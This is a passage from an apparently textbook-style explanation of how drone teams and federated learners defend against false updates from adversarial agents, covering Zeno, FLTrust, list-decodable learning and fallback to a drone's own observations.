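| Method | Premise it replaces | What must still hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test updates on trusted data | The server has only the agents' reports | The data are clean and representative, and at least one agent is honest | Collecting and protecting the data |
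| Return several answers | The server must give one answer | A known minimum share of the data is honest | Someone has to choose among the answers |
| Rely on one's own observations | Any agent may be an adversary | The agent's own sensors work and it can act safely alone | The agent loses its teammates' help |

### Testing updates on trusted data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server judge each update by its effect. The server applies each agent's update to the current model separately and measures the loss, or prediction error, on a few examples of its own. The score of an update u is

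loss before u − loss after u − ρ × (length of u)²,

where ρ is a small positive constant. The last term penalises large updates, which could do more harm if they slipped through. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

The designer must choose b to be at least f and less than n, so one honest agent can be enough. At least n − b agents are honest, and the server averages n − b updates, so a false update can enter the average only by displacing an honest update that scored no higher. The adversaries can't gain by outnumbering the honest agents, because an update's score doesn't depend on how many agents send similar updates.

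The server must draw its examples at random from the same source as the honest agents' data, and only after the updates arrive. Otherwise, an adversary could design an update that scores well on those examples and does harm elsewhere. In theory, one example per round is enough. Xie and colleagues used four in experiments where 20 agents learned to classify small images from batches of 100. When faulty agents were in the majority, the team learned better with their method than with the mean, the median or Krum.

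They prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, but some error may remain however long it runs. Apart from constants, this error is proportional to the variance of the honest gradients multiplied by

(b − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − b)².

For seven drones with four adversaries, this factor is 0.33 if b = 4, 1.5 if b = 5 and 9 if b = 6. A server with trusted data therefore doesn't need an honest majority, but it still needs a limit on the number of adversaries. A false update can reach the average without outscoring any honest one if the limit is too low, and the server discards useful updates if it is too high.

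A later method, *FLTrust* (2020), also has the server collect a small, clean dataset. In tests on six datasets, it withstood a large share of malicious agents, including attackers that adapted to the defence. Its models were as good as those plain averaging produced without an attack.

The trusted data must cover the situations that matter. If the server's examples all come from clear days, an update that makes drones crash in fog may score well. An honest update from a drone that trains over cliffs may score badly if the server has examples only from harbours.

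Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the server has to use a few noisy flights to estimate how an update affects future reward, and it needs new flights as the policy changes.

### Returning several answers

Suppose three of nine drones are honest, and the reports form three equal groups around 10, 40 and 70 km. Any group could be the honest one, so the server can't safely choose between them. But it can return all three locations, and at least one will be right.

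Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study this approach, known as *list-decodable learning*, for problems with many dimensions. Let α be the share of data points that are honest. The other points may be anything. If the variance of the honest data is at most σ² in every direction, their algorithm returns a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/α. With high probability, at least one candidate on the list differs from the true average by at most a constant times

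σ × √(ln(2/α) / α).

| Honest share α | 1/α | Error in units of σ, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 5.5 |

The server could also return every report it received, at least one of which is honest, but an honest report contains all of that agent's noise. With a million parameters and a typical error of σ in each, the report would be about 1,000σ from the true average. By contrast, the limit on the best candidate's error doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

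The algorithm gives each data point its own estimate and fits each estimate to its point while keeping all the estimates inside a small ellipse. False data can affect the honest estimates only by changing the shape of this ellipse. Points that change it substantially stand out as outliers, and the algorithm removes them. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster and returns one candidate from each.

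False data close to the honest data may survive, but they can't move the result far. False data farther away may form their own cluster, which adds a wrong candidate to the list without displacing the right one.

The guarantee requires at least d/α data points, where d is the number of parameters. With α = 1/3, a position on a map requires only six, though the probability of success is high only with more data. A policy with a million parameters requires three million, far more than a fleet could supply if each drone sent one gradient. The designer also has to assume a minimum value of α, so this method still depends on a limit on the share of false data.

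Someone then has to choose from the list. If it contains three possible locations for the boat, the team can search all three, with up to three times the effort. An operator choosing among three policies can test each one, provided that no adversary controls the tests or measurements.

A small amount of trusted data can make the choice easier. Charikar and colleagues describe a *semi-verified* model, in which the learner has a few checked data points as well as a large untrusted dataset. The learner uses the untrusted data to narrow the possibilities to a short list of m candidates, then uses the checked points to choose among them. The number of checked points it needs is roughly proportional to log m, so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number.

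### Falling back on one's own observations

An honest drone can rely on at least one honest team member, itself. If its own camera shows the boat, it can fly there even if all its teammates report a different location. As long as its sensors and software work, false messages can't reduce its expected return below what it would get by ignoring them. But a hostile drone can still ram it, and it can't perform a lift that takes three drones by itself.

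The drone can cooperate with its teammates while their reports agree with one another and with its own observations, and switch to acting alone when they don't. It can detect a problem from a single honest report that contradicts the false ones, so it doesn't need an honest majority.

Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow the crew to keep flying and land safely. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red if the outputs of two programs differ. Neither system has to work out which program is wrong. But if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the fallback doesn't start.

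Such a fallback needs a safe state, which is easier to provide for a train than for a drone over the sea. It also lets any single adversary stop normal operation. One faulty program can turn the Swedish signals red, which keeps the railway safe but stops the trains, and a single hostile drone can make its teammates stop cooperating by sending reports that contradict theirs.

When a drone can't check its teammates' reports, it has to decide in advance whether to rely on them. Suppose an honest drone finds the boat on 90% of flights if most of its teammates are honest, on 10% if most are hostile, and on 85% if it searches alone. If q is the probability that most are hostile, relying on the reports is better when

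90(1 − q) + 10q > 85,

or when q is below 6.25%. If the drone has seven teammates and each is hostile with probability 0.1, the answer depends on whether they turn hostile independently. If they do, q is 0.27% and the drone finds the boat on about 89.8% of flights by relying on them. If one cause turns them all, q is 10% and the figure falls to 82%, so the drone should search alone.
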